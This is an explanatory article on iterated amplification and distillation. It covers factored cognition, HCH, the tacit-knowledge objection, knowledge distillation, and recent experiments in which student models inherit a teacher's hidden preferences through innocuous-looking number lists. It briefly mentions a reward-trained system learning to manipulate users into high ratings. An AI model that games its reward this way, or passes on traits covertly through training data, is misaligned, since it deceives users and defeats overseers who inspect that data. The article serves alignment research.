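# Distillation in iterated amplification: can training on examples pass on knowledge that messages cannot carry?

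## What is iterated amplification, and what is the tacit-knowledge objection to it?

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to perform or to check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in essays from 2016 on and tested it with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. The method alternates between two steps, amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by calling an AI model many times to handle parts of it. Distillation trains a new, fast model to reproduce the answers that the person and the old model reached together. The new model gives the person better help in the next round, so the person can take on harder questions.

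Amplification uses short written questions and answers. Much human expertise is hard to express that way. For example, a doctor may recognise a disease at the bedside but be unable to say which signs they relied on. Critics conclude that the method loses such expertise as soon as it splits up a task. Distillation makes this conclusion less certain, because a model that learns from examples can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down.

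### Why the method splits work up

Machine learning needs a training signal, some way of telling how well the system is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the method, sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs or judge a system's performance by watching it. Neither source works for tasks such as designing a city's transit system or securing a large computer network, because no single person can do the task or tell whether it has been done well.

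Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for results can be a slow way to get a training signal, as when the effects of an economic policy take years to show. Training on a stand-in measure is quicker but riskier. For example, a system rewarded for the satisfaction that users report may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

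Imitation carries less of that risk, but a model that copies a person becomes only about as capable as that person. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Ajeya Cotra, 2018) presents the scheme as an attempt to escape this trade-off. The training stays narrow and imitative, while the work that the model imitates improves from round to round.

That improvement comes from splitting tasks into smaller ones. The scheme assumes that a person who cannot do a task can still name the smaller tasks it consists of, and can do very small tasks outright. In OpenAI's example, a person divides the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and keeps dividing until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. For Christiano and colleagues, the split only has to be good enough for several copies of the model, coordinated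 by a person, to do somewhat better than one copy alone. Even a ten per cent gain gives the next model something to learn from.

### The loop

Write H for the human who splits questions and combines the answers; the literature also calls H the overseer. A(0) is the first model, which learns by imitating H at work alone. Amplify(H, A) stands for the combined system of H and many calls to a model A. Distill(T) stands for training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system T, the teacher. One round of the method is then

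A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

H stays the same person throughout, and only the assistant improves. Cotra's pseudocode instead starts from a model with random weights. The result is nearly the same, because H ignores the random assistants' useless replies and answers unaided, so the first distillation copies H.

Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices directly. In Go, the rules decide who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard. What counts as a good answer depends on how H divides questions and weighs the replies, so the standard also lacks whatever H's way of dividing questions leaves out.

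Amplification and distillation have opposite effects on ability. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen describes amplification as raising a system's ability from X to X + a, while using more time and computing power. Distillation restores the speed but loses some of the ability, which leaves X + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is larger than d. Distillation never adds ability in this description, so anyone who hopes it will carry over knowledge that amplification cannot is relying on it for more than the basic scheme requires.

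### One question through the loop

Christiano illustrates amplification with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When H asks the model this directly, it replies that it doesn't know. H then asks an easier question, how to measure solubility, and the model replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a given amount of water. H next asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and the model answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. H divides the second figure by the first and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The model could supply every fact the answer needed, but H had to plan the questions and do the division.

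Distillation comes next. What reaches the student from this episode is a single pair:

("Which dissolves better in water, salt or sugar?", "Sugar, by a factor of about six.")

The training pair doesn't include the three subquestions. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this answer to this question more likely. After training on many such pairs, on many subjects, the student should be able to compare solubilities in one step. In the next round, H can make the comparison with one call instead of three and use the remaining calls for something harder, such as ranking ten powders.

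In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, each time H works through a question, the system stores the full transcript, including the subquestions and their answers (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A). A separate network trains on these transcripts to predict H's moves, so that it can stand in for H and save the human time. The student trains only on the pairs (Q, A).

They ran this loop on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human. In one problem, the model is given a rule σ for shuffling up to 64 items and must find where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σ^k(x). The program splits the shuffles in half. To find σ^(2k)(x), it has the model find where x lands after k shuffles, and then where an item in that position lands after k more. For an odd number, it adds one last shuffle. The program can answer questions about two or three shuffles without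 the model. Once the model has learned to answer those, the program can use it to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen after the model has learned those, and so on.

The student never saw a correct answer from outside the loop, yet on all five problems it learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The shuffling problem took 7,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. So the loop can build long computations out of short ones. But all five problems have a known, fully explicit recipe for splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

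### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition means solving a task by splitting it into small subtasks for workers who each see only their own part. The non-profit Ought ran a research project on it, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, which probably don't include a technical question about a field of physics you have never heard of. During those 15 minutes, you can then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that their replies come back immediately. Finally, every copy gets 100 assistants of its own, and the question is what you still couldn't answer.

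Cotra states the optimistic reply as an assumption of the whole scheme. The assumption is that there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with similarly able assistants and unlimited memory and time can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and that at least some people are above it. The tacit-knowledge objection is directed at this assumption.

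In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker sees only a question, the subquestions he or she has asked so far, and the replies. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5019 can ask one colleague for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the results. The colleague who computes 300 × 5019 doesn't need to know what the number is for. Workers communicate only through messages, which are questions or answers of limited size. A message may contain pointers, which are references to data that the recipient can open or pass on unread, so a group can work through a whole book while each member reads a few sentences of it.

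If the tree of workers grows without limit, the result is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano defines it as a human who answers questions with access to a machine, where the machine answers exactly as that same human would with access to the machine. Each copy of the human can therefore consult further copies, without end. Nobody could run HCH. With 100 assistants per worker, the top four levels alone would contain more than a million people.

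Distillation makes the tree computationally feasible. Suppose that H makes two calls per question. If A(0) does the work of one person, then A(1) imitates a team of three, A(2) a team of seven, and A(n) a team of 2^(n+1) − 1, but each answer takes only one model call. With perfect distillation, the models would get closer and closer to HCH. Distillation also makes the practical method different in kind from the ideal, because knowledge passes from one round to the next through training, whereas inside the tree one copy of H can learn from another only through messages.

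### The objection

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone does but that they cannot state in a form others could use. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known formula, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell", and *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins by remarking on "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance with no idea how she does it, or with a wrong idea. We recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give of it would fit millions of other people. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses assemble likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture was only one clue among others. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but the lists are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside.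 Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the particulars while we attend to the whole they make up, and that a particular loses its meaning once we attend to it alone.

Some hard questions depend on a judgement of this kind about a whole case, such as whether a patient's scattered complaints add up to one illness. In a factored system, each worker sees only a fragment of the case. Because the expert cannot write down the criteria for the judgement, the workers cannot check them one by one and combine the findings, and no set of short questions and answers will reproduce the judgement. Adding workers doesn't help, since they are all copies of the same H and none of them can state the criteria.

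This leaves room for much unspoken skill. H uses intuition on every fragment, judging quickly and without giving reasons, and a worker who finds one log line suspicious need not say why. But the method loses the skills that require seeing more of the case than any one worker sees.

How much that matters depends on what the intuitions are. Some are shortcuts for reasoning that a large tree of workers could write out in full, and people who are hopeful about factored cognition expect it to recover what matters in this way. Other intuitions are patterns that a person has absorbed from thousands of cases, possibly without any underlying chain of reasoning. The objection is about this second kind. Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, concedes that "some human capabilities can't be broken down into pieces", the stock example being translation between languages, but proposes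 to keep splitting tasks anyway and accept the loss. Others have made the objection with rarer talents. Alex Zhu, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan*, sees no reason why explicit verbal reasoning should be able to reproduce the intuitions of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

### Two answers

One answer is that distillation avoids the objection because the student learns from examples rather than explanations. Polanyi accepted that teachers regularly pass on tacit skills by pointing at examples, and that the pupil who succeeds has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". The student in iterated amplification also gets examples without a theory, and it need not reach the answers the way the workers did. Christiano and colleagues write that it may "learn heuristics that treat the problem holistically", which they consider an advantage because solving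 an interesting problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient.

The paper's longest example, a choice between two designs for a transit system, suggests how this could work. H has to weigh the disruption of building against the benefits to different groups of passengers, and may have no formula for doing so. H's answers would reflect these weights even though no message states them, and a student trained on enough such comparisons could learn them.

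The other answer is that the objection still applies after distillation, but to the source of the examples instead of the messages. Polanyi's medical student learns from a physician who has the skill, whereas the student model learns from Amplify(H, A(n)), which splits its work. If that system cannot make the expert's judgement, its answers will be wrong where the judgement matters, and a student that imitates them well will make the same mistakes. In the shuffling experiment, the student was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied, as one would expect. The transit example does not settle the matter, because H sees all the considerations together while weighing them, so the teacher has the skill.

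The training of A(0) is a special case because H answers whole questions alone. An unspoken skill can pass into the examples, but only for questions that H could have answered without help. From the first amplified round on, the disagreement is about whether the answers of a system that splits its work can contain a pattern that none of its workers could see or state, and whether a student trained on those answers would find it.

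## What does a distillation step pass on that a written answer does not?

A written answer addresses one question, while a distillation step uses thousands or millions of answers to adjust a single set of weights, which the student then applies to every later question. Training can therefore store a pattern across the answers even though no single answer states it.

### How a student learns from answers

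The teacher, Amplify(H, A), first answers a large number of questions. Each question x_i goes into the training set together with the teacher's answer y_i. Given x_i, the student assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss measures how badly it predicted the answer that the teacher gave:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, N for the number of examples, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) for the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. This loss is usually called cross-entropy, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. If the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of one half, its loss on that example is one bit. At one in 32 the loss is five bits, and at certainty it is zero. The student predicts a longer answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss on the whole answer is the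 sum of the losses on its tokens.

A gradient update then changes the weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. The update moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, and η sets the size of the step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version of the method that trains the student by imitation "imitative amplification". Christiano and his co-authors expected many applications to train on rewards instead, but used imitation in their own experiments.

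A very small student model shows how the updates pick up something the teacher never states. Suppose the teacher compares pairs of transit designs, A and B. The student has only two inputs: m, the extra minutes A saves on an average trip, and t, the extra years A takes to build. It computes a score s = w₁m + w₂t and gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Both weights start at zero, so the student initially gives A and B equal probability.

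In the first example, A saves three more minutes than B but takes one more year, and the teacher chooses A. With natural logarithms and a step size of 0.1, the update moves the weights to w₁ = 0.15 and w₂ = 0.05. In the next example, A saves one more minute and takes two more years, and the teacher chooses B. This moves the weights to about 0.09 and −0.06. The student's score for a design now rises with minutes saved and falls with years of building, and each extra year cancels out about two thirds of a saved minute.

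Neither example mentions an exchange rate. More examples will shift the rate until the student predicts the teacher's choices as well as it can with two weights, and the teacher may never have been able to state the resulting rate. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and the same updates also teach its earlier layers which features of a question to compute, so nobody has to list features such as minutes and years in advance.

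The student learns a rule that predicts the teacher's answers, which may not be the rule the teacher used. If the designs that take longest to build are also always the most expensive, the examples don't show whether the teacher chose based on build time or cost. A student that learned the wrong rule will match the teacher's answers until it is given a cheap design that takes a long time to build.

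### Soft targets

A neural network teacher computes a probability for every possible answer to a question, so it can give a student more than a single answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained students on these probabilities, which they called soft targets. They wanted to compress large models, or groups of models, into single models that needed little enough computation to serve many users, and they named this kind of training "distillation".

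"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". The ratio contains information about which things resemble each other that the label "BMW" omits. Similarly, a classifier may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse.

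Numbers this small hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities. A network computes a score z_i for each answer i and converts the scores into probabilities by

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. At a temperature of 20, the answer that had a chance of one in a million becomes half as probable as the leading answer, and the one-in-a-billion answer about a third as probable. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to T = 1 for use. If p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i the student's, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score z_i is (q_i − p_i)/T. One example therefore corrects the student's opinion of every possible answer.

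After training on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network assigned to each possible digit. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, which the smaller network never saw, so some of what the large network learned from those images reached the smaller one through the probabilities alone.

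Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors came from a single number, a general bias against answering "3". After the researchers raised that number, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. They chose the correction to suit the test images, which flatters the second figure, but even the first would be impossible without information about threes in the teacher's responses to other digits. (Other researchers have since found traits of a teacher passing through data with no visible connection to them.)

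Soft targets also reduce the number of examples a student needs. In a speech recognition task, a network trained on all the data correctly classified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound. When trained on 3 per cent of the data, a network reached 44.5 per cent with ordinary training and 57.0 per cent with soft targets.

This efficiency is the main thing soft targets add. If a teacher gives plain answers drawn at random according to its probabilities, the average correction over many answers at a temperature of 1 is q_i − p_i, which a soft target supplies at once. Plain answers can therefore carry the same pattern, but slowly, because an answer with a one-in-a-million chance turns up about once in a million draws. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that soft targets look like plain answers when the teacher is nearly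 certain of everything. They then lose much of their advantage.

For iterated amplification, training on plain answers matters more than training on probabilities, because the human H writes down an answer without attaching a probability to each alternative. The 2018 experiments used plain answers throughout.

Detailed signals remain valuable in current work on language models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to improve a model at mathematics, then distilled the improved model back into the original one. The student reached the teacher's level seven to ten times faster than reinforcement learning had. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses its computing power to search for good strategies, and a student that copies the result can skip the search.

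### Fifty thousand bits, and who can use them

By a rough calculation, a large set of plain answers can hold more information than a short written rule. Suppose a teacher sorts 10,000 case histories into 32 diagnoses. Picking one of 32 possibilities takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so the labels carry up to 50,000 bits. A written rule of 200 words has about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits at eight bits per character, and its actual information content is much smaller because English is so predictable.

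The labels carry at most 50,000 bits, and they carry that much only if all the diagnoses are equally common and the student can predict none of them beforehand. Some of those bits will record the teacher's mistakes. If every diagnosis followed from the 200-word rule, the labels would add nothing for someone who had the case histories and the rule. The student's loss on new cases gives an idea of how much of the labels' content is a pattern it can learn. If that loss falls from five bits per label to two, the student has learned to predict three of the five bits.

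A message could carry the same 50,000 bits. The labelled cases fit easily into a file, and in Ought's scheme a worker can receive a pointer to data of any length. The difference from distillation is that the worker doesn't have time to read the whole file. If each case history is 100 words long, the file contains a million words. A worker who reads 250 words a minute gets through 37 cases in 15 minutes and would need about 67 hours to read them all.

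About 270 workers could read the file between them. Each would then have to send a short message describing what they had noticed, and any pattern that nobody can put into words would be left out. Training doesn't require these messages. Each case changes the student's weights a little, and the changes accumulate over ten thousand or ten million cases, so the student doesn't need the file or a summary of it when the next patient arrives.

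People can also learn from thousands of cases, as doctors do over years of practice, but the workers in the tree cannot, because each has only minutes and starts afresh with every question. A large enough tree could overcome this limit by doing the training arithmetic by hand, with each worker doing one multiplication and passing along pointers to the growing list of weights. But the pattern would then be in the list, where no worker could read it, and the tree would have carried out a distillation of its own. The contrast is less sharp if the worker is a language model, since such models can pick up some patterns from examples in their input without any change to their weights.

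### The first test of the loop

Christiano and colleagues built the loop in 2018 to test whether a student could learn from a teacher that depends on the student's help, which is useless at first. In each of their five tasks, the student gets a body of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. A full-size context has 64 elements or entries.

| Context | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
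|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for shuffling items | Where does item x end up after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| A list of definitions, such as x := f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What do the values add up to for all strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1??, where ? is either digit? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
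| Points in separate trees, with one labelled point per tree | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Points joined by one-way arrows | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

The student is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it takes the entire context as input. Six of its layers process all the facts together, and three more use the result to answer the question. The hand-written program that plays the part of H is given only the question. It can look up individual facts, such as whether an arrow runs from one point to another, and it receives them correctly and immediately. It must query the student for everything else.

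H', the network that stands in for the program, also sees only a sequence of questions and answers, never the context as a whole. H' has to keep learning for as long as the student does, because the student's replies change during training.

Training begins with contexts of size 8 and moves to larger ones whenever the student predicts at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

Errors can build up, since answering a question at one level requires several correct answers from the level below. If the student is right 99 per cent of the time and a question takes two calls to the student, the teacher is right about 98 per cent of the time. In the experiments, these errors stayed small enough for training to succeed on all five tasks.

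The loop learned almost as fast as supervised learning on correct answers, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. This is because producing one training answer takes three to ten calls to both H' and the student, although the student then trains on that answer about ten times.

The table lists far fewer calls than the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning used, because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. Christiano and colleagues expect the same advantage on realistic tasks, though with more calls.

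The student has access to more information than the part of the teacher that directs the work. To add up the values for a pattern with six gaps, the full tree of subquestions has to look up all 64 strings. The trained student has all the values available and answers after one pass through its layers. In the paper's phrase, the splitting into subquestions is "discarded as an artifact of training". Christiano and colleagues hope the student learns holistic heuristics instead, but they did not examine what method it uses.

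The experiments involved no tacit knowledge, so they cannot show whether distillation transfers it. The answers followed from the facts and the known recipe for splitting questions. The students learned shortcuts for reasoning that a patient worker could have written out in full. No human took part whose judgement might have gone beyond the recipe. OpenAI said it had avoided using people at first because they would introduce complications, but planned to use them later.

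The supervised comparison confirmed that a fast network can also learn these tasks, but there are many others it cannot learn. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give the example of multiplying large whole numbers. People can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single digits remain, but a small network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that it is not generally possible to distil an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. One remedy they propose is to let the system go back to splitting the problem whenever the fast model is unsure, which keeps the slow procedure in use after training.

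The 2018 tasks were also easier because they used a fixed set of questions. The student can only help with subquestions that resemble its training questions, and in these tasks the subquestions were smaller questions of the same kind. With real problems, someone would have to work out which subquestions will come up and train the student on them.

### What followed

No published experiment up to 2026 appears to have run the full loop on real questions, in which a person or a model of a person splits each question, a student learns from the combined answers, and that student assists in the next round. In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one implementation, from 2018, and of no published research on tasks in natural language. Their document describes three projects that could fill this gap, but they were not working on them.

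*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a small follow-up using the 2018 method, made the overseer fail at a set rate and measured what the student learned. The student became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it. In 2018, when the overseer was a program that made no mistakes, the student had always been less accurate than the amplified system. The experimenter calls the new result encouraging but adds that such a tiny model on easy tasks does not yield many insights.

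Most later work has kept only part of the scheme. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) kept the splitting of questions into smaller ones. It uses language models to answer questions about scientific papers, such as whether a study on drowning used a placebo. One step finds the passages about the groups in the trial, another extracts the groups, and a third identifies the placebo, a video about dog bites. The developers can inspect every intermediate result and repair the step that failed. They deliberately avoid training the whole chain end to end, so no student model learns from its answers.

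Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta ran only one round of distillation in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They had the language model Llama-2-70B answer questions by a slow method with extra written steps, removed the steps, and trained the same model on the final answers. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the model's accuracy before training was 30.0 per cent when it answered directly and 44.5 per cent with the slow method. After training, its accuracy when answering directly was 98.0 per cent.

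Part of that jump came from filtering, since the researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept only those that won a majority. Without the filter, the score was 87.5 per cent. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered the same way, gave 69.5 per cent, so much of the gain came from practice on the puzzle and the rest from the slow method.

Distillation for language models often trains the student on the teacher's written reasoning, which the 2018 student never saw, as well as on its answers. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares students that learn from a teacher's final answers with students that also learn from its reasoning. When the students could reason before answering, accuracy rose from 34.7 to 37.5 per cent as the share of training examples with reasoning went from 20 to 60 per cent.

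Other researchers have run many rounds without anyone splitting the questions. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with their digits reversed. They then had it answer 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers, trained it on its own answers, and moved on to 18 digits. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had given it no correct answers beyond 16 digits.

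This works because a model that has mastered problems of one length often gets the next length right. In amplification, by contrast, the teacher does better because it combines several calls. On multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, errors accumulated from round to round until the process failed. Lee and colleagues prevented this by discarding suspiciously short answers and taking majority votes among answers from several models or samples.

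*LADDER* (2025) comes closer to splitting, since the model writes easier variants of a problem and works up from them. This method raised a small language model's score on a set of university-level integration problems from 2 per cent to 82 per cent. But the system uses a numerical check to identify right answers, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks that have no such check.

Even with a perfect check, the gains may not keep growing. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model trained repeatedly on its own verified solutions to string-manipulation problems. The model improved from round to round, but in every training run the original model overtook it when allowed enough attempts per problem. Training had made the model likelier to find, in its first few attempts, solutions that the original could already find with more.

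The start-up Deep Cogito calls its training method for commercial language models iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* describes amplification as "subroutines that usually involve more computation", whose results the model then absorbs into its weights. The company applied the method to a model with 671 billion weights, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) credits it with giving the models more "intuition". According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the model runs chains of reasoning during training. The descriptions don't include a person who divides questions and weighs the replies. Intuition here means a shortcut for reasoning that the model has already written out, not a pattern learned from experience that nobody could state.

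## What do experiments show about what passes through examples?

Training examples can pass on a trait that people do not find when they read them. In one series of experiments, a language model that showed a preference for cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer cats too. In other experiments, by contrast, a model learned to copy its examples but failed to apply the lesson anywhere else.

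### Number lists that carry a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the cat effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. The researchers first give the teacher a trait through a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune (further train) a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model and is never given the prompt. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

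When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Some students do more than name the animal, as in the answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

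These lists come close to directly testing whether training can pass on what a message cannot. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as showing little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or a language model judge. A worker who received the lists in a message would probably learn nothing about cats from them.

Readers can detect the teacher's preference more easily in some of these data than in others. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests and a filter removes any answer that refers to the thing the teacher likes. Feng and colleagues report that people and model judges can often still identify the preference from the remaining answers. Lists of numbers may also be less opaque than they seem. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced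 every number in the lists with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher used each number. In a small model called Pythia-160M and two variants of it, the scrambled lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In four larger models from the OLMo family, they produced 5 to 36 per cent. A reader can count how often each number occurs, but would have no reason to connect those counts with elephants, the preference in the OLMo tests.

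### The theorem about one small step

Training on numbers can affect a preference because the same weights produce both. A change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's may also change its answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and the student start from the same weights and the student takes one small training step.

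A simplified version of the argument goes like this. The teacher acquires its trait by moving its weights a small step d. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on an input x change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its step is proportional to

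s = average over x of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

The product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = average over x of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If d was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, a small enough student step will strengthen it too, or at worst leave it almost unchanged. The inputs x can be unrelated to the trait.

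Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero, and its liking for cats is w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher on cats raises each weight by 0.1, so its liking for cats becomes 0.2. The model's output on number questions depends only on w₁. A student that learns to match the teacher's numbers raises w₁ to 0.1 and leaves w₂ at zero, so it gets half of the teacher's liking for cats. The theorem requires a shared starting point because in another model, the liking for cats might be w₂ − w₁, and the same training on numbers would reduce it.

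Real training takes many steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started with the same untrained weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of real digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

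The student's updates were typically almost at right angles to those that would have improved its digit recognition. The average cosine between them was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But the cosine was positive on 78 per cent of the steps, and the small gains added up over about 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

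### How much the starting model matters

In language models, a shared starting point makes the transfer of a bias much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers biased toward an animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no bias. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median gain in that group was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their original training data, 19 per cent of the students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

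Teacher-student pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage when the student trained on the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of the teacher's numbers. But those probabilities can reflect the teacher's bias towards animal words, and excluding animal names from the training loss sharply reduced transfer.

In iterated amplification, this dependence affects the two parts of the teacher differently. The old model A(n) may well share its starting weights with the student, so its unstated leanings could pass to the student even through answers on unrelated subjects. The human H shares no weights with any model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect H's unspoken knowledge to pass in this way. For the student to learn that knowledge, it would have to show in the answers themselves.

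### What passes is often simple

A preference for cats is a small thing to transmit, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of its transmission to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and training on the number lists the teacher writes shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift in the trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. When they cancelled it in the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost no preference.

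The account also predicts which traits will pass. The steering vector could not make the original model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) similarly describes the signal as spread widely through the model but "low-dimensional", meaning that a few numbers can specify it.

Students may pick up a cruder version of the teacher's trait. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 per cent for the original model. The training had passed on the subject but little of the attitude. For the colour crimson, the attitude did make a difference.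 Students named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 per cent when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also shift towards traits similar to the teacher's.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect is an accident of one training method, LoRA. Most experiments use it. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose "rank" limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that LoRA causes it. They also found that the effect was fragile. One student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13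 per cent when there was no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

Feng and colleagues overturned the conclusion about LoRA by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank. The lowest ranks then transferred the trait best. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

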